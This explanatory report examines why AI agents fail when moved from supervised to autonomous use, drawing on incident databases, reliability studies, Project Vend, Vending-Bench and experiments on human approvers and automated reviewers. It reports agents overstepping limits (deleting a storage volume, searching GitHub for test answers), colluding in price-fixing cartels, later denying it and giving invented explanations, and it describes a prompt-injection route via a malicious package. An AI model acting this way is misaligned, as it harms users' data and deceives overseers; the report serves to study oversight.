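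Compilers of incident databases can take months to add an event. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's inbox on 18 June 2026, almost four months after her post. Its compilers rely on people to submit reports, so it omits failures that a company fixes without telling anyone, for example by restoring a backup. Its definition of an incident is deliberately broad and includes both a fatal driverless car crash and a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition.

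Each entry in Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* needs a source and a word-for-word quotation from it, and the compilers set aside anything they can't verify. They also record what the agent could access, whether a safeguard existed and held, and whether anyone was harmed. With enough entries, readers could use these fields to learn which safeguards fail most often among published incidents, but not how often agents fail, because nobody submits the actions that went well.

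### Nearly a million tool calls

The best public data on actions that went well comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its public API, the interface other companies use to build on its models, and had Claude classify each call from the surrounding context.

About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, which leaves about 200,000 calls in the sample with no visible safeguard. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

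These three percentages don't show how many irreversible actions lacked a safeguard. All 8,000 might have come from well-protected agents, or all from the unprotected fifth. A deployer would care more about that number than about any of the three percentages.

Irreversible actions are also not always harmful. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but is usually what the customer wanted. The PocketOS deletion seemed irreversible for two days before it turned out to be reversible, and Claude would have had to classify it without knowing about Railway's backups.

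Claude probably overstated how often humans were involved, so the 73 per cent is an upper limit. In a selection that Anthropic's staff checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The safeguards figure could be too high or too low, because a customer may review the agent's work later, outside the data that Anthropic can see.

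Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a job has many steps, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring the harder jobs.

The sample is also limited to one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of it, partly because a long programming job contributes hundreds of calls and a short office task only a few. Many of the riskiest calls appear to be security tests with nothing real at stake. Claude recorded what type of action each call was, but not whether it was a mistake.

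### How all the figures can be true at once

The two 80 per cent figures are compatible because they measure different things. SailPoint's is the share of companies in which an agent had ever taken an unintended action, while Anthropic's is the share of individual actions taken by an agent with some safeguard. A company can count towards the first figure even if every action its agents take counts towards the second.

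Even a rare failure becomes almost certain if an agent acts often enough. If each action independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the mail-order company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong. Over a year, or 365,000 actions, the chance of at least one bad failure is about 97 per cent. If every company had such an agent, nearly all of them could report an incident in a survey, even though 99.999 per cent of the actions caused no trouble.

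A thousand such companies would together have about 3,650 bad failures a year, but an incident database might contain only 30, because most companies would fix the damage without telling anyone. The figures from surveys, incident databases and tool calls could therefore differ without contradicting one another.

We can't infer from a survey result of 98 per cent that agents are unreliable, or from a database with 30 entries that they are safe. To calculate a failure rate from either number, we would need to know how many actions the agents took and how many failures went unreported. Neither the surveys nor the databases provide this information.

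### The rate that nobody has published

None of these sources gives an agent's failure rate before and after it was allowed to act alone, which would help a deployer decide whether to make that change. The surveys don't separate incidents by autonomy setting, and the databases contain only failures. Anthropic's sample contains both successes and failures but doesn't label them, and Anthropic can't link separate API calls into sessions or follow one agent from one stage to the next.

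Anthropic's data on Claude Code comes closer, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions there. New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

The higher interruption rate is weak evidence that agents fail more when they act alone, because users interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who approve each action also have little need to interrupt, since they can stop the agent by refusing the next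 prompt. Anthropic's comparison of harmful actions in manually approved and automatically reviewed sessions is more direct evidence, but actions were reviewed in both.

Comparing supervised and unsupervised agents at different companies wouldn't show how much supervision helps either. Deployers tend to grant autonomy for work they consider safe, so the unsupervised agents may have easier jobs. They could then have a lower failure rate even if supervision prevents a lot of damage. A fair comparison would follow the same agent on the same kind of work before and after it is allowed to act alone.

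It would also need to count the mistakes that people stopped. Suppose the mail-order company's agent proposes 10,000 deletions under supervision and 10 of them are wrong. An employee refuses six of those, so the company wrongly loses four records. The agent then deletes alone and gets 10 of the next 10,000 deletions wrong, so the company loses 10 records. The agent's error rate is the same, but a manager who looks only at lost records would think that it had got much worse. With a log of refused proposals, the manager could see that the difference came from the missing check.

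Few companies could measure even this difference reliably. The company would need about 30,000 deletions at each stage to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 4 lost records per 10,000 from 10, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Someone would also have to check all 30,000 deletions that the agent made alone, which is the work the company granted it autonomy to avoid.

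## Why does a system that worked under supervision fail when it acts alone?

Often the system was already making mistakes under supervision, and a person was stopping them. Once that person leaves, the mistakes take effect, although the model hasn't changed.

Suppose each action an agent proposes is wrong with probability *e*, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The probability that an action is wrong and also gets past the reviewer is *e*(1 − *c*). Putting this in place of *p* in the earlier formula for rare failures gives the chance of at least one uncaught error in *n* actions:

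1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

Suppose the mail-order company's records agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong. If an employee catches 90 per cent of its errors, the chance of at least one uncaught error in 1,000 actions is about 10 per cent. If nobody reviews the actions, the chance is about 63 per cent.

An agent that no longer waits for approval can also do more work, which raises *n*. The error rate in the table stays at one in 1,000.

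| Share of errors caught | Chance of an uncaught error in 1,000 actions | In 5,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 39% | 92% |
| None | 63% | 99% |

These catch rates are illustrative. An employee who approves everything without reading it catches no errors, so ending the review would not change the error rate.

The formula assumes that errors are independent of each other, and that the reviewer's catches are too. But errors often cluster, for example when one date filter controls a whole batch of deletions. Suppose each batch contains 20 records and one filter in 1,000 is wrong. The average is still one wrong deletion per 1,000, but the chance of any wrong deletion in an unreviewed run of 1,000 falls from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. However, each wrong filter deletes 20 of the company's records at once.

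Clustering also changes how much loss a reviewer prevents. An employee who checks deletions one at a time, catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones and stops the batch at the first error they catch would cut the average loss from a bad batch from 20 records to about 0.1. An employee who approves the whole batch from a list has only one chance to notice the problem, so at the same catch rate the average loss is 2 records.

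One error can also cause the next. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, says that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. A reviewer who rejects the first wrong action also prevents the ones that would have followed.

### The same task, run again

An agent can also fail alone at a task it completed under supervision, because its results vary from run to run. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured this on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent all ten times. It solved roughly 42 per cent on some attempts but not others. A deployer who tried each task once under supervision could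 easily have counted many of these as solved.

The researchers then tested possible causes by changing one thing at a time. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the researchers removed this randomness from three smaller models. Two became more consistent and the third became less consistent. All three still failed some tasks they could sometimes solve.

Clearer instructions helped more reliably. In one condition, the researchers rewrote each task to state what would count as success. In two others, an agent that failed could try again up to five times, either knowing only that it had failed or with feedback from a simulated user (another language model) on what was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed in all three of its runs.

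| Model | Original task | Clarified task | Retry, told only of failure | Retry, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

The last two columns come close to an experiment on what a supervisor contributes. For Kimi 2.5, about half of the gain came from the chance to try again and half from the explanation. People who work alongside an agent routinely give it such explanations, often without thinking of this as supervision. An agent acting alone loses those explanations as well as the refusals. The comparison probably overstates the loss, though, because the simulated user had access to the grading results, and a real employee often wouldn't know what was wrong.

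Cosmetic changes to the environment also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less reliable. When two of the three runs had such changes, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent. GPT-5's drop was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's result barely changed.

Conditions usually change in important ways when a system moves from a supervised trial to live use. Summer Yue's real inbox was far larger than her test inbox, and the timing that stopped NASA's Remote Agent had never occurred on the ground. Neither trial showed how the system would behave under the condition that later made it fail.

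Newer models are still inconsistent from one run to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. If *p* is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five.

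Consistency was low for all the models. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, which combined consistency with two other measures, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also made many of the models fail more often. The same models coped well with technical faults that the researchers introduced on purpose. An employee who sees an agent misread a request can rephrase it, but an agent that works through customers' emails unsupervised has to rely on the customers' original wording.

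An agent working alone would be safer if it could tell when it was likely to fail and ask for help. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they will be right. But on the general assistant tasks they have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest have become worse. Such an agent might correctly estimate that 80 per cent of its work is right and still not know which fifth to send to a person.

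Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They tested only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. They also didn't compare supervised agents with unsupervised ones.

### Over-reach

When something blocks an agent's task, the agent may find a way around it that serves the task in a narrow sense but that nobody authorised. The PocketOS agent ran into a login problem and deleted a storage volume to fix it. According to TechTarget, the model Kimi K3 was supposed to solve a challenge in a closed test environment, but used an unintended internet connection to look for the answers on GitHub.

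Supervised trials can hide this tendency. If the agent proposes an unauthorised step, the reviewer refuses it and perhaps supplies the missing password, so the trial ends well. The agent may also never meet an obstacle if the deployer picks routine tasks for the trial.

AI developers now test for over-reach and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a low overall rate of misbehaviour but an increase in "overly agentic" behaviour when the model operated a computer. For Opus 4.8, it reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 overall but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

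OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including unauthorised transactions, deletions of data and attempts to get around controls. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI also has a new test, based on lessons from the Hugging Face attack, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model exceeds its intended scope. The design is sensible because an unauthorised route is most useful to a model when the authorised one can't work.

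So over-reach has become less common in some newer models, but it hasn't fallen steadily or disappeared. The developers ran these tests themselves. The tests mostly compare models with each other, so a deployer can't use them to estimate how often an agent will over-reach on the deployer's own systems.

A lower rate of over-reach can also lead to more damage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, explains why Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time also posed its greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for people to follow, and its users have an incentive to supervise it less. If a new model over-reaches half as often per action, but its deployer lets it take ten times as many actions without review, the number of unreviewed over-reaches rises fivefold.

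### Causes inferred from accidents

Researchers have measured inconsistency and over-reach in repeated tests. Most of the evidence for other causes comes from accidents, where someone has inferred the cause from the damage, and some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

The safest explanations concern access. If the PocketOS token had allowed only changes to web addresses, Railway would have rejected the deletion, and no experiment is needed to establish that. In the same article, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne says that access to data, tools and outside systems can greatly increase the damage from a mistake. During a supervised trial, excess access usually does no harm because the reviewer rejects any misuse, so the deployer may not find out that the system has it.

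A limit that exists only as a written instruction depends on the agent obeying it. Replit's agent broke its instruction not to make changes, but it couldn't have destroyed the records if Replit had blocked it from writing to the live database. Under supervision, the employee who approves each action also enforces the instruction, so the company may wrongly conclude that the agent obeys it on its own.

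Yue's explanation, that the software lost her instruction when it condensed the conversation, is less certain. Software condenses conversations because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. A short trial may never fill the window, so the instruction survives every time and appears dependable.

Anthropic warns of the same problem in Claude Code, so the mechanism is real. But Yue's explanation holds only if the summary dropped her instruction and the agent would otherwise have obeyed it. The Replit case is a reason to doubt that the agent would have obeyed. A saved copy of the summary could show whether the instruction was missing, but finding out whether the agent would have followed it would require repeated runs with the instruction left in.

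Mistaken beliefs about what an action will affect are the hardest cause of failure to establish. An agent knows about a system only through its training, its instructions and whatever it looks up, and a storage volume's name may not reveal that live data depends on it. An engineer at PocketOS might have recognised the volume in an approval prompt and made up for what the agent didn't know. But the evidence that the agent was mistaken about the volume comes from its own later statement.

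An agent that reads web pages, files or messages can also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in them.

### Project Vend

Accidents usually show only the worst few minutes of an agent acting alone, but Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, have watched agents run small businesses for months. In Project Vend, Anthropic let an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler.

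The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Customers also talked it into discounts and free items. After one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

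On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It later returned to normal, and Anthropic never established what triggered the episode.

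The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, rewrote the instructions and added tools, including a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. It also prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Anthropic opened shops in New York and London. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, it's unclear how much each change helped.

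Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. In terms of the formula, Cash's catches weren't independent of Claudius's errors, because a reviewer that shares an agent's misjudgements will miss the errors they cause.

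Claudius still had poor judgement in unfamiliar situations. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee explained that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. It also offered someone a job as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make each purchase, and customers could not persuade the agent to buy anything by itself.

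Claudius's results improved late in the second phase partly because Anthropic's staff had grown tired of trying to trick it. Anthropic then let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try, and they exposed more weaknesses. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents in the newsroom ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

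*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within a year the machine had led to AI-run shops and cafés. For one shop in San Francisco, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage (Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a local report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The loss doesn't reflect only Luna's decisions, because Andon Labs' founders signed the lease, which costs $90,000 a year.

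Project Vend shows how agents fail when they run for a long time with little supervision. It can't show how many of those failures closer supervision would have prevented, because Anthropic didn't run a comparable shop in which a person approved every decision.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also built a simulation of the business, in which it can test many models on the same task, several times each. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) described the first results. Each decision, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was simple, but a run could involve more than 20 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs.

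Yet every model failed in some runs. A model might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and some models got stuck in long "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. One early mistake could ruin the rest of a run, as Venkata warned. The failures had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so lost text doesn't seem to explain them, though it may explain what happened to Yue.

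The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs scores each model by its average bank balance over five runs.

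| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra earns roughly a quarter of that. The balances are averages, so they don't show how often a model had a disastrous run.

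Some of the early failures have gone, at least in the best models. Andon Labs reports that the top performers use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of getting worse, whereas earlier models could stop functioning partway through. Confusion about identity also seems to have faded. Futurism quotes Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, as saying that models used to be in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" and often didn't realise they were AI systems, but now understand their situation well. Gullibility has declined more slowly. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before getting the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

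The newest models fail in other ways. When several of them ran competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and sent its competitors to expensive suppliers. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These models stayed coherent and tried to finish with as much money as possible. Under the benchmark's instructions, only the final balance counts.

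An agent that behaves better can score lower. Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 earned less (Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026)) and isn't among the top ten models. A company that promoted agents on profit alone would choose Opus 4.7 over Opus 4.8, and might discover the deception only after it had stopped reading the agent's emails.

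### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion at PocketOS, Jer Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and many news reports treated the reply as a confession. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by continuing the text in front of it. Here that text included the safety rules, the deletion and a question from an upset user. An apology listing the broken rules was a likely continuation whatever had led to the deletion.

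Claudius, for example, gave a false explanation for its identity confusion. After it noticed that the date was 1 April, its notes described a meeting in which Anthropic's security team supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic confirmed that no such meeting took place. Claudius gave staff this story as the reason for its behaviour, and without Anthropic's records it might have sounded plausible.

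Explanations can also be self-serving. Andon Labs argues in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models find ways to rationalise bad behaviour that their training rewarded. In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an account it gives afterwards, because nobody has complained about the action yet. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's written reasoning was a good reflection of what the model then did. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that written reasoning may leave out part of what happens inside a model. It may also become less informative. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that models naturally explain less of their work in plain language as they become more capable.

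An agent's account of its actions can still suggest what to check. The PocketOS agent claimed to have guessed, which is a reason to check the log of its tool calls. The log would show whether the agent had looked up what else used the storage volume before it acted, whatever it believed at the time.

To find out why the agent chose to delete the volume, someone would have to recreate the situation in a safe copy and run it many times. Ten runs wouldn't be enough, because if the agent deletes the volume in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten will include a deletion. With a few hundred runs, an investigator could change one thing at a time, such as labelling the volume as live data or giving the agent the correct login, and see whether deletions became less frequent.

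## Do human approvers catch dangerous actions?

In the largest published test, people answering approval prompts caught about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic reported this result when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code. Approvers did much better in two smaller studies, where bad requests were far more common and some prompts included more explanation.

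### One planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands its automated reviewer blocked.

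Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only the testers or only the reviewer caught. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent (943 commands). The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had been as good at spotting those as they were at spotting the rest, so the commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people too.

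Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of this drop may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Choosing the moment of the dangerous prompt at random would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

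The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and 82.2 per cent said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who assumed the study's environment was disposable could reasonably have approved a command that would be reckless on a work laptop. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

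The experiment also measured only whether the reviewer blocked dangerous commands. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100 per cent and been useless, so the 89 per cent is hard to judge without the share of safe commands that the reviewer blocks, which Anthropic didn't report for this experiment. It did report that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one block, but not how many of those blocks were mistakes. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result.

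No one seems to have independently repeated the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison, who often criticises the security of coding agents, accepted its main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the reviewer had still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

Willison was more doubtful about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking helper program, which then steals data, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. The evaluation is also weak evidence that the reviewer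 itself works, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models even with the reviewer switched off.

### The catch rates in the formula

The two catch rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier formula for uncaught errors, 1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. Suppose again that the mail-order company's agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong (*e* = 0.1 per cent) and takes 1,000 actions.

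- With the testers' catch rate (*c* = 0.136), the chance of at least one uncaught error is about 58 per cent.
- With the automated reviewer's (*c* = 0.89), it is about 10 per cent.
- With no review at all, it is about 63 per cent.

On these figures, an employee who approves prompts as the testers did lowers the risk by only about five percentage points. This is only an illustration, because the error rate is made up and the catch rates come from commands chosen for being clearly dangerous. An agent's own mistakes are often less obvious, like a wrong date filter in a normal-looking deletion. The reviewer might also share the agent's misjudgements, as Claudius's manager did in Project Vend, and would then miss more of the agent's real mistakes than of the planted commands. The formula also uses a single catch rate for the whole run, although the testers' rate fell as they went on.

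### Two studies with higher catch rates

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an independent, preregistered study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, including permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

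Some of the over-reach they let through was hardly dangerous. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, they blocked about 68 per cent of the over-reach. Someone who approves an unrequested call may be glad of the help, so people who approve over-reach haven't always failed to notice it.

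In Yan's second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, and because the reviewer had referred all of these, the result still measures human judgement. If the reviewer had blocked all ten actions instead of referring them, it would have stopped those seven, along with three that the task required. Kiro's practice of sending doubtful cases to the user therefore depends heavily on how well the user decides.

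A third group set its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They put off most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, but approved 67 per cent of the over-reach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. If the number of prompts were all that mattered, fewer prompts should have made people more careful. The comparison isn't fully randomised, though, because Yan later recruited extra people directly into the third group.

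*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what the approval prompt should show. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

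The 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0 per cent of these bad requests. The rate was 43.3 per cent when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and 32.5 per cent when it also included the user's original instructions and a full history of the agent's steps. The last version arranged the same facts around one statement of what the action would do, and volunteers approved 24.2 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The gain from rearranging it could be due to chance, since each version had only 20 volunteers.

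The better prompts also took longer to answer, with a median decision time of 33.2 seconds for the last version and 16.3 seconds for the conventional prompt. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Volunteers also approved fewer of the legitimate requests, 85.8 per cent instead of 91.7 per cent. A deployer who wants informative prompts will probably have to show fewer of them.

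| Study and type of prompt | People | How often a bad request came up | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous command | 1,053 | Once in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | Half of the requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 20 | Half of the requests | 75.8% |
| Yan, plain-language description of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

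The studies differ in too many ways for the table to show which factor matters most. But Anthropic's experiment is closest to real use in one important respect, the rarity of dangerous requests. Volunteers have good reason to stay alert when every second request is dangerous.

Approval prompts in working products tend to give users little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show a raw command on a single line. Even when the command is short, a user who reads it carefully can be unable to tell whether it is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a program called "setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, runs whatever code is in the file.

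### Vigilance and complacency

Researchers studied similar problems in factories and aircraft long before there were AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation for failures. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, she argued that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who no longer do the work by hand also gradually lose the skill they need to judge it.

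An approval prompt avoids part of Bainbridge's problem. It stops the agent until the user responds, so the user can't miss it by looking away. But the user can respond with one key press, without reading the prompt.

Rare targets are easier to miss, even for someone who is looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Rarity may partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse than the volunteers in the smaller studies.

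Reliable automation also makes people check it less, which researchers call complacency. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't remove it. A developer who answers approval prompts in the middle of other programming work has divided attention of this kind. If complacency works the same way with agents, hiring more experienced approvers wouldn't be enough, and a better agent could make the problem worse by giving them fewer errors to find.

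People also pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, which is often called approval fatigue when the warning is an approval prompt. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with approval fatigue, though ordinary tiredness or boredom could also have caused it.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of approval prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. Giri and Raina report that in one week of interactive command-line sessions, Amazon's agent, Kiro, asked for permission before 15.8 per cent of tool calls, and users approved 97.1 per cent of those requests.

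A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 at the mail-order company is dangerous. An employee who reads every prompt and never makes a mistake approves 99.9 per cent of them, and an employee who reads nothing approves 100 per cent. The company can hardly tell the two apart by their approval rates. To distinguish them, it would need prompts whose right answer it already knew, such as Anthropic's planted commands.

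The refusals are just as hard to interpret, because a user may refuse a command for being dangerous, for being slow, or because they have thought of a better approach. Users refuse 3 per cent of prompts. If dangerous commands make up a smaller share than that, the refusals could in principle include all of the dangerous commands or none of them.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that the same users will say no when they find a reason to. It doesn't show that they catch 13 times as much danger in plans, because people can also reject a plan over matters of taste in how the work is done. Reviewing plans may still be a better use of their attention. An employee who reads "delete customers with no order for two years" can spot a wrong cut-off date that they would miss in a database command.

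Developers' own accounts suggest a mix of careful and careless reviewing. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people rarely overstate their own carelessness. But 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This selective reading is sensible if the prompt makes clear which requests are dangerous.

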